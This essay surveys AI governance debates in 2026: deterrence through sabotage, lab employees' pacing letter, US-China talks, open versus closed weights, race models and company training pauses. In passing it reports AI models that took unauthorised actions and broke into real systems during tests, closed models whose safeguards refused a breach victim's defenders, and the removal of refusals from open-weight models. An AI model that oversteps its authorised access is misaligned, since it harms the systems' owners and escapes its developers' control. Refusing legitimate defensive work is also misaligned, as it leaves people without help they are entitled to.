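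Critics have attacked most parts of this. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to superintelligence, argues in *Refining MAIM* that the red lines are unclear and that nobody could monitor them. A nuclear test is easy to recognise, but it's much less clear when an AI project has become intolerable. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) makes the related point that countries would struggle to see how far a rival had got.

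MIRI also doubts that sabotage would stop progress, because an attack on a data centre would spare the researchers, their ideas and any copies of the weights stored elsewhere. The threat may not be believable either. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine America or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that deterrence works only if the important people on each side already believe in it.

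Secrecy can also weaken deterrence. Sabotage that looks like bad luck may delay a project, but its owner won't know that a rival caused the delay and will probably try again.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argue that no superpower would do nothing while a rival turned an AI lead into permanent superiority. If so, threats of sabotage will come whether or not anyone adopts MAIM as a policy, and governments might as well make those threats stable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum partly agree. They think deterrence and racing both raise the risk of escalation, but deterrence at least gives safety researchers more time. They expect deterrence to be temporary, because better hardware and algorithms will keep making dangerous projects easier.

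Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) works better as a forecast than as a plan. A frightened government may well try to sabotage a rival's AI project, but if it can't tell whether the rival is breaking a treaty, it also can't tell when sabotage is warranted. MAIM therefore needs nearly as much information as an agreement would, and a mistake could mean an attack on a data centre that posed no threat.

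### The Pacing the Frontier letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that their companies might be close to automating AI research, that society might need "the option to buy time", and that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

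akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the list from the first day, counted 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Willison (2026) later gave the total as 1,324. They included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. Dean Ball, who had worked on Trump's AI Action Plan, signed as an OpenAI employee, saying he didn't know whether a slowdown would be necessary but that having no plan for one would be negligent.

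OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, noted that SpaceX's AI company was conspicuously missing. According to a rough count he quoted, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's.

It's unusual for so many competitors to sign the same text, and some of the signatories run the research they are worried about. But we can't tell from their signatures whether the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, because even in one, everyone would rather hold back together than race together. Axios took the pessimistic view in its headline, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The companies can't easily agree to slow down on their own, because such an agreement may break antitrust law.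 One OpenAI signatory raised that problem, and it is a good reason to want the government involved.

Some people thought the letter was too weak. Nate Soares of MIRI said that experts disagree over whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2–20% or more than 90%, and that officials would immediately close a bridge if experts gave similar estimates of its chance of collapse. An earlier petition went much further. CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports that more than 50,000 people signed a call in October 2025 to prohibit superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and strong public support for building it.

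In September 2026 the New York State Assembly (2026) published a letter from the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws, who urged AI companies to agree on a pacing framework immediately. According to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*, however, Trump asked American AI companies not to slow down, so that they could keep their lead over China.

Later that month Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took the case to the UN Security Council. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amodei proposed starting with something every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build ways to check each other's promises, and then a global alert system. Altman said OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would do so again.

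Not everyone at the council trusted their motives. Pakistan's representative warned that safety measures must not become a way to deny technology to other countries. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said the greater risk was a few companies and countries controlling AI. When his staff were fighting off OpenAI's models, the safeguards on closed American models blocked their requests for help, so they used an open Chinese model.

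### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments have talked more than Trump's speeches suggest. In 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that people must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start formal talks on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said at the time that one aim was to keep advanced models away from non-state actors. The two countries can share that goal however much they compete.

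In September Trump told the UN General Assembly that America rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. The same week, Bessent met Chinese officials in New York and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. The White House then announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a communication channel for such incidents, and China's foreign ministry confirmed both.

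A channel like this could be useful even if it slows nobody down. If in July OpenAI's models had broken into a Chinese company instead of Hugging Face, Beijing might have taken it for an American attack. A quick phone call could have prevented a crisis, but only if OpenAI knew what its models had done. Hugging Face found the actual intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In Bessent's account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, neither government put this in a written statement. Nobody has said what counts as a major action. A commander who approves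 everything a machine recommends has still technically taken part in the decision, and Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that without clear limits commanders under pressure could come to rely on those recommendations.

None of these agreements limits how fast either country builds AI, and neither government has published a way to check them. But they show that the two rivals can agree on something while the race continues. Regular talks are a very small start for a country that needs more confidence before it holds back.

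### The UN and autonomous weapons

The widest negotiations concern autonomous weapons, which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines in *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* as weapons that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. The 128 states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have discussed them for more than ten years.

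On 21 November 2026, states agreed to spend two years developing an international instrument. Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, and that the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. The convention works by consensus, so a few powerful states could weaken the result. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate", and the final text says "develop". The experts who draft the instrument will also recommend whether it should be binding.

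The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement, although the Secretary-General had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity. The Red Cross wants states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and to restrict the rest. In October, 163 states had backed negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee.

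Even a binding treaty would govern only one use of AI, and it would be hard to enforce. Software can determine whether a drone waits for a human's permission to fire, and an army could change that software after inspectors had left. The countries that most need to accept the rules build the most advanced weapons, and any of them can still block a binding text in 2028.

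## Controlled access or open release

Even if America and China agreed to slow down, someone would still have to decide who may use the models that already exist. Some people think developers should keep the most dangerous models away from most people, while others think everyone is safer when developers publish the weights.

The two camps agree about most models. In Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good and denies ever asking for a ban. On the other side, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter about US policy backed by 25 organisations, concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". They disagree about the few models that might help someone start a pandemic or shut down a power grid.

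### The case for controlled access

Threats of sabotage may restrain a government because it has data centres to lose. They would probably have done little to restrain Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. The cult had limited expertise, and Hendrycks and colleagues fear that a similar group with AI's help could do far worse. Their strategy therefore adds nonproliferation to deterrence, so that governments limit the capabilities of groups whose aims nobody can change.

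The risk of misuse depends heavily on how many people can use a model. Suppose one person in ten million would try to start a pandemic if a model could show them how. A group of 10,000 users would have about a one-in-a-thousand chance of including even one such person, while a group of 100 million would include about ten. Nobody knows the real rate, but with harm on this scale, it would have to be extremely low for general access to be safe.

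Hendrycks and colleagues want three layers of protection.

Keeping track of AI chips would help keep them from terrorists and help inspectors count them. Chips could also require regular authorisation to keep working and shut down if moved to a prohibited country.

Developers would protect their weights against well-funded terrorists and against employees who believe everyone should have them. Hendrycks and colleagues don't think companies can realistically keep out the best foreign spies. Trying would take years and drive away the Chinese researchers American companies depend on. They also think public release may be a far greater threat than theft by a rival superpower, because terrorists are much more likely than a superpower to make a bioweapon. They suggest an international ban on releasing the weights of any model that matches an expert virologist.

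Developers would combine refusal training, filters, identity checks and "circuit breakers", which interrupt a model when its internal processing starts to involve weapons. Each safeguard can fail, but an attacker would have to get past all of them. A virologist who proved their identity and purpose could still get help that anonymous users could not.

Publishing the weights removes most of this protection. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that one person can remove a model's refusals and share the altered copy with everyone else. Users can also weaken the safeguards by accident when they retrain a model for their own work. Staff at Z.ai, which publishes the GLM models, helped write the framework.

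Open weights also give attackers privacy. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe argues that hackers who used closed models risked exposing their methods and targets to the developer, but that with GLM-5.2 they could get nearly the same help on their own machines.

The strongest reason for caution is that a developer cannot undo an open release. While nobody knows how dangerous a model is, the developer can keep it closed and still release it later.

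### The case for open release

But waiting leaves defenders without the model. The letter's signatories argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable ability. They also think relying on a few closed models is dangerous, since one breach or hidden fault could affect everyone who depends on them. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, warned in an interview quoted by Quartz (2026) of "one single point of attack, one single source of failure".

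The best example for supporters of open release is the Hugging Face breach, in which closed models refused to help the victim. According to Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, Hugging Face's staff used GLM-5.2 to analyse more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions and contain the attack. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that OpenAI had switched off its own models' restrictions for the test, so the safeguards hampered only the victim. Developers of closed models could partly solve this problem by approving defenders in advance, but a small company might not apply until it was already under attack.

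Another argument is that far more people want to protect software than to break it. If attackers do 1% of the searching, and everyone searches equally well, defenders will be first to find about 990 of every 1,000 flaws. Each flaw a defender finds can lead to a fix that protects every user who installs it. But attackers will be first to find the other ten, and one may be enough for a serious attack.

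Open weights let academic researchers study a model from the inside and check its developer's claims more thoroughly. The letter's signatories compare open weights to open-source software, whose users can read the code and repair it. The comparison is only partly right, because nobody can read a model's weights like code, and a developer who corrects a fault can't make people replace the copies they already have. Researchers might also get much of what they need through special access to closed models, though the developer would then decide who could study them.

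Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute told MIT Technology Review that the clearest argument for open models is that they help prevent a few organisations from controlling the technology. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises the article, adds that the top eight models on one leading ranking were all closed. Open release has therefore given everyone else access to nearly the best AI.

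Other governments have a more practical worry that hospitals and ministries renting an American model could lose it if Washington changed the rules or the company withdrew it, whereas nobody could switch off a downloaded copy. Some countries want alternatives. TechSpot reports that Reflection AI, an American start-up, has worked on models for South Korea as part of a government-backed project. *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai in July 2026 to create an AI organisation that would rival American-led governance. Xi told a conference there the next day that countries should oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI.

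Open weights make a country less dependent on the developer, but it still needs chips and may have to wait for someone else to publish the next model. Chinese models carry other risks. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* cites tests in which several of these models wrote less secure code for some users than for others.

Both camps have money at stake. Cheap open models threaten Anthropic's sales, while Nvidia sells chips, and Huang told Axios in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026) that "Free AI should be great for chips". But commercial interest doesn't explain every position. Google and OpenAI both sell closed models, yet Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that they also signed the letter within days.

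### How long one flaw stays dangerous

The offence-defence balance describes whether a technology helps attackers or defenders more. It depends heavily on timing, for example in the case of a software flaw.

On day 0, an attacker and a defender both start looking for a flaw in the same program. Without AI, the defender takes 100 days to find it and 20 more to write a patch, which comes out on day 120. The attacker would need 200 days to find the flaw alone, but the patch reveals where it is, and the attacker has a working exploit 20 days later, on day 140.

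Now suppose a model can find the flaw in five days and write an exploit in one. An attacker with the model can strike on day 6. A defender with the model also finds the flaw on day 5, but people still have to check the patch, so it comes out on day 10.

Users are exposed from the day an exploit works until they install the patch. Suppose a browser updates itself in 2 days, an ordinary company takes 30, and a power plant that can't easily shut down takes 300.

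| Who has the model | Browser: days exposed | Company: days exposed | Power plant: days exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 10 | 280 |
| Only the attacker | 116 | 144 | 414 |
| Both from day 0 | 6 | 34 | 304 |
| The defender from day 0, the attacker four months later | 0 | 10 | 280 |

Supporters of open release can argue that if the attacker already has the model, giving it to the defender cuts the company's exposure from 144 days to 34. Supporters of controlled access can respond that exposure falls to 10 days if the defender gets the model four months earlier, because the attacker has to study the patch without AI. Both sides can accept these figures and still disagree about whether attackers would really have to wait for the model.

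The company is also worse off when both sides have the model than when neither does. Without AI, users have 20 days to install the patch before anyone can exploit the flaw. With AI on both sides, the exploit is ready four days before the patch. Developing patches faster can't make up for this if users are still slow to install them. Hendrycks and colleagues note that some critical systems go unpatched for years, sometimes because the software's maker has gone out of business.

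Real defenders face many flaws at once. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models these flaws as a queue, with new ones arriving while defenders patch old ones. In one example, AI speeds up the attackers fourfold and the defenders get no help. The backlog of unpatched flaws nearly doubles, and exploits rise more than sixfold, from 2.06 to 13.23 per unit of time. Giving AI to both sides doesn't always solve the problem. In another of the paper's examples, AI speeds up patching but leaves the discovery of flaws as the bottleneck, and the expected number of exploits grows without limit.

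Defenders may gain the advantage in the long run, since a flaw that everyone has patched is gone for good. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes one case in which Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that looks for vulnerabilities, found one that attackers already knew about, and developers fixed it before anyone exploited it. But defenders will keep that advantage only if they remove old flaws faster than people and AI systems introduce new ones.

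Biology looks much worse for defenders. Amodei worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while defence would take years even with an effort like Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up Covid vaccines. Researchers might use AI to design a vaccine in days, but people would still have to test it, manufacture it and give it to billions of people while the virus spread by itself.

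Hendrycks and colleagues would therefore let a dual-use technology spread widely if it helps defenders more than attackers, and restrict it if it helps attackers cause catastrophic harm. If it helps attackers but the damage stays local, they consider the answer debatable. This approach is sensible, but it doesn't apply neatly to a general-purpose model. The same weights may improve browser security and badly weaken biosecurity, so an open release has to be safe even in the area where the risk is greatest.

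### What a release adds

Marginal risk is the harm that a new release adds beyond what people could already do with search engines, textbooks and older models. If an attacker has a 2% chance of succeeding with existing tools and a 3% chance with the new model, the release adds one percentage point. If an equally useful open model is already available, the new release adds nothing.

Besides showing that a model can do something dangerous, testers therefore need to measure how well people do with the tools they already have and how much the safeguards on closed models hinder them.

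The risk added by releasing GLM-5.2 openly depends on which models it is compared with. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that it was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but significantly weaker than the best closed American models. It seems to have added little risk beyond those closed models, but more beyond other open ones. If Saxe is right, the privacy it gave attackers was an extra risk even where a closed model had the same skills. Another Chinese open model, Kimi K3, later beat it in a joint British and American test that The Decoder describes, so publishing a second model like GLM-5.2 now would probably make little difference.

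Marginal risk can also be misleading over a series of releases. If ten models each add one percentage point to an attacker's chance of success, together they add ten, yet each developer could truthfully say that its own model hardly changed anything. A developer may reasonably consider only the release it is deciding on, but a government setting policy has to consider the whole series.

The same comparison applies to benefits. Publishing a model's weights adds little to security if defenders can get equally good help from a closed model, but Hugging Face's staff could not.

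### The factual questions that divide them

1. **How long can anyone keep a capability restricted?** The gap of four to seven months that AISI found in hacking skill had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. A few months is plenty of time to update a browser and far too little to replace the software in a power plant.
2. **Would serious attackers get the capability anyway?** If they can steal weights, defeat safeguards or manage with weaker models, restrictions mainly hurt defenders. If they depend on public releases, restrictions buy time.
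3. **How much does a model help with a biological weapon?** The answer depends on whether attackers mostly lack information or laboratory skill, and studies of uplift try to find out.
4. **Can safeguards survive a download?** *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), which surveys possible methods, describes their eventual effectiveness as unclear. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from helping with exploits or offensive cyber operations.
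5. **Can closed developers reach enough defenders?** A head start for large technology companies does little for a small water utility or a foreign hospital that can't get access.
6. **Is concentrated power the bigger danger?** Nobody can test this like hacking skill. Someone who fears terrorists most and someone who fears governments most could agree on every other answer and still choose differently.

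Testing before release could help with several of these questions. The mandatory tests that Amodei wants would cover both open and closed models. The Manhattan Institute proposes giving American developers antitrust protection so they can cooperate on security. In exchange, they would publish capable open models on a regular schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation. Z.ai has already tried a form of staged release. In August 2026, it was giving only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3, in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The weights later became available to everyone.

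A test in one country can't stop a developer in another from publishing a model. Amodei accepts that China would have to take part. He thinks it might, at least on biological weapons, because a pandemic would threaten China too.

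## Does competition make developers less careful?

A test before release protects people only if the developer will act on a bad result, and acting on one is harder when a rival is about to launch. Opponents of racing think competition makes developers less careful. Researchers have studied this with mathematical models and an experiment, and companies have had to choose between caution and speed several times since 2022.

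### When caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a simple model that later work still builds on. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, so every precaution slows the team down, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

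A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if anybody's AI causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and let D be the leader's advantage. If the leader chooses safety s, its rival has two options:

- It can let the leader win. The leader's AI works with probability s, so the rival gets s(1 − e) on average.
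- It can overtake. Because it starts D behind, it has to cut its own safety to just under s − D, and it then gets about s − D.

Overtaking is worthwhile if s − D is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e. A leader who wants to stay in front therefore can't choose a safety level above D/e, and has no reason to choose a lower one. Since safety can't exceed 1, the winner's safety is min(1, D/e), as Armstrong and colleagues report.

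Suppose D = 0.2 and e = 0.5. The winner's safety is 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. If the leader tried a safety level of 0.7, the rival could win with a safety level just under 0.5. Its expected payoff would then be just under 0.5, compared with 0.35 if it stayed behind. If e rises to 1, the winner's safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. If e is 0.2 or less, the leader can take every precaution and still win.

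In this model, the leader cuts its precautions because the rival could overtake it, even though the rival never does. The dangerous AI therefore comes from the most capable team rather than a reckless outsider.

As supporters of staying ahead argue, a bigger lead makes the winner safer, but the lead has to be over the nearest competitor, not just over another country.

### More rivals and more information

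To find the average risk, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score, so with μ = 2, ability can matter up to twice as much as carelessness. Their formulas then give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 |
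|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 0% | 20% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 19% | 33% | 44% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 23% | 42% | 45% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger. When every team's capability is public, the danger rises because the best two of five teams are likely to be closer in capability than the teams in a two-team race. An exception occurs when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

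More surprisingly, Armstrong and colleagues conclude that teams would be safer not knowing where they stand in the race. A team without this information gains little from dropping one precaution, because doing so will probably not change who wins. But if two teams know they are almost level, they also know that a small cut in precautions would decide the race. Armstrong and colleagues admit, though, that secrecy makes it harder to build trust.

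These results depend on strong assumptions: there is one race with one winner, teams can't respond to what the others do, and precautions always slow a team down, so customers never prefer a safer product. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out, the results also assume that a disaster hurts every team equally. A team therefore loses no more by causing a disaster than it would if a rival caused one, which makes taking risks more attractive than it would be if the team responsible had to pay for the damage.

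### Races that last for years

Real developers release new models every few months and watch each other closely. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, analyze a theoretical race between two firms that can speed up, slow down or stop at any moment. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. A disaster can happen only while the best model is ahead of that knowledge, and it permanently ends both firms' profits.

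Both firms race when the danger is low. When it is high, they hold back even without a law, because each wants to protect its future profits. At levels in between, they could do either, like the two countries in the stag hunt. Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain, but in some versions of the model even very fast safety research doesn't rule out a race.

Fudenberg and Koh also reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Armstrong and colleagues about information. They find that restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide a new capability until release, because a firm that secretly speeds up can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams can't react to each other, so openness can't deter cheating. Fudenberg and Koh's model is closer to how the industry works, but in it, firms know how dangerous the technology is. Real firms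 that underestimate the danger might race even when the model, given the true level of danger, predicts restraint.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines how firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. It finds that with more firms, more of the industry's resources go into speed. Above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm that drops out would still suffer from a catastrophe someone else caused, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. This could explain how someone can sincerely warn about AI and still spend billions building it.

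*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models labs' progress from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms the best human experts in every field. In the model, three competing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If one rule set the pace for all three, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be about 4%.

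Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed that racing labs put half their computing power into making models more capable. These figures aren't forecasts, and the comparisons between policies are more useful than the totals. Making every lab spend 25% of its computing power on safety, instead of 5%, cuts the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to about 54%, because the labs still race. For the same reason, Gan expects the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six leading AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, to do little to slow the labs. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed.

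Gan also finds that labs would slow down if each published its discoveries immediately, because none could then get ahead. This is an argument for openness, but it requires far more than publishing the weights of a finished model. Gan notes that real releases come late, leave out some of the research and reach foreign rivals.

### A race between volunteers

Because nobody can rerun the AI industry with fewer competitors to see what changes, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) used a game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited people online and paired them, with each person playing a company developing a technology.

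In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe moved them one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points right away (2.4 instead of 1 if the other player chose Safe). From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won a 100-point prize, and players who tied shared it.

But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the game. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by their group's maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90%. A winner in the 60% group who chose Unsafe in three rounds out of nine had a 20% chance of losing everything.

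Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting the data. They expected players to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected players' general appetite for risk, measured with a choice of gambles, to predict how they played. The data supported neither prediction, and the 60% and 90% groups behaved almost identically.

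The researchers added the 10% group later, and its members chose Unsafe somewhat more often than the others. The caption to one of the paper's charts reverses this result, but the test statistics are clear. So players paid some attention to risk, but not enough to choose differently at 60% than at 90%.

The researchers then looked for other patterns in the main sample of 338 people. These findings are exploratory. Nobody predicted them in advance, so they are more likely to be flukes. The clearest was a link between a player's choice and their rival's last move. In a simple analysis, the odds that someone would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if their rival had just done so. In an analysis that allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the link was less than half as strong and just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

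The evidence that falling behind makes players less careful is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Players who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe after a round in which both players chose Safe, but this result was significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates suggest that those further ahead were more likely to choose it again.

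The experiment can't show that competition made anyone less careful, which is a bigger problem for applying its results to AI companies. Everyone in it had a rival and played under the same competitive rules, so the researchers couldn't compare people who were competing with people who weren't. The unsafe option also paid more in every round, so some people might have chosen it even without a race.

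The volunteers also risked only their own winnings. A company's mistake can hurt other people, which may make carelessness more tempting. But a company also has lawyers, customers and regulators to worry about, and it has much longer to think. The experiment is most useful for suggesting what to look for in real companies, especially whether one developer's shortcut makes its competitors more likely to take one.

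### What the companies did

The models give different results for what happens when one developer slows down alone. In Armstrong and colleagues' race, a leader who is too careful loses. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that rivals also slow down if the developer's promise to do so is convincing. In Gan's model, rivals slow down only part of the way, so the careful lab achieves much less than a rule covering every lab would.

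According to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, Anthropic finished training its first Claude chatbot in the summer of 2022 but held it back for more safety testing, partly because CEO Dario Amodei feared starting a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and the race began anyway. The decision to wait probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei told the magazine the decision was probably right but "not totally clear-cut".

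In February 2025 Anthropic's safety staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was nearly ready for release, might help people make biological weapons. Competitors were rushing to release their own models, and Anthropic was raising money at a valuation of more than $61 billion. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on reporting by Bloomberg, says that Amodei found the decision to delay painful but ordered more tests. After almost a week, the testers concluded that the model was less dangerous than they had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late. Competition didn't stop the company from checking, but a bad result would have tested its caution much more than this short delay did.

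In its responsible scaling policy, which other companies later imitated, Anthropic promised to weaken a model, postpone its release or find another temporary fix if the model crossed a danger threshold before the necessary safeguards were ready.

In late February 2026 Anthropic removed its promise to stop regardless of what its rivals did. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge* (2026) reports that the company would now delay a dangerous model only while it believed it had a "significant lead". Anthropic's stated reason was that the world could become less safe if only careful developers paused, because the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research at the frontier.

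The leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model behaves almost exactly this way, taking full precautions when its lead is big enough and cutting them when a rival is close. But precautions matter just as much in a close race, and close races are normal in this industry. Amodei says American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

A company can have good reasons to rewrite a safety policy. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argued that researchers understand AI risks too poorly to get such policies right the first time, so companies should publish rough versions early and keep improving them, as they do with their products. This argument supports changing a rule that turns out to measure the wrong thing, but it does little to justify dropping a rule because competitors haven't adopted it. Anthropic's change was at least partly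 of the second kind, and the company gave competition as the reason, which makes the change the clearest evidence that competition can weaken a safety commitment.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training after their models took unauthorised actions against real computer systems during tests.

The pauses mostly affected reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. OpenAI stopped this training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. When it announced the pause in August, it was still holding back its largest planned run. The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning* reports that Altman said the whole field would have to agree on safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime". OpenAI also expanded its monitoring and expected this to use about 20% as much computing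 power as the work being monitored.

Anthropic's pause was less uniform. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reports that the company stopped its riskier reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks, along with some hacking tests. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing new features for a time. Most of the training had resumed by the start of September.

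Two fierce competitors each gave up some speed without a law or a formal agreement. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, observed that they now seemed to be competing over who took safety more seriously. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that in late September OpenAI also halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised concerns.

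But both training pauses came after something had gone wrong in public, when carrying on might have been more damaging than stopping. They are weak evidence of what a company would do if its own tests showed a danger that nobody outside knew about.

Outsiders also had to take the companies' word for much of this. *OpenAI Suspends Frontier Model Training for Two Weeks* (Liu, 2026), a report in Chinese, quotes online commenters who wondered whether "paused for safety" might become a way to explain a training run that was going badly. There's no evidence that this happened, but the worry is reasonable because a pause for safety and a pause for a failing run would look much the same from outside. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needed predictable and verifiable pacing, not a series of improvised decisions.

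### Anthropic's November delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced a delay that, by Amodei's account, did not follow any particular incident. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model, the first stage of training, from November to January. The company would spend the extra six weeks or more on security and on getting its models to behave as intended. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* distinguishes this from a separate decision to hold back the general release of some finished models while Anthropic improved the filters that catch misuse. (Some press reports combined the two and described a six-week release delay.)

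The six-week delay, which Amodei called "substantial" in an industry where the leaders are so close together, looks smaller given how quickly Anthropic's models were improving. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, a company that stopped all work for six weeks of the year would still make as much progress in the other 46 as it would have made in 92 weeks at the old speed. Anthropic delayed only one stage of work on one model and kept releasing others that autumn.

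The announcement came in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", which mostly argues for new laws. Amodei still opposes stopping AI development altogether. The proposed law would include the mandatory tests and the power to block models that Amodei called for in June. It would also require frontier developers to assess the risks of models they use only internally and to give independent evaluators nearly the same access as employees.

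Another of the proposals covers AI that builds its own successor. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that the essay proposes an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days before any frontier company could use a much more capable model to develop the next one, except for safety work. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait on its own, and the difference gives a rough idea of how much competition matters.

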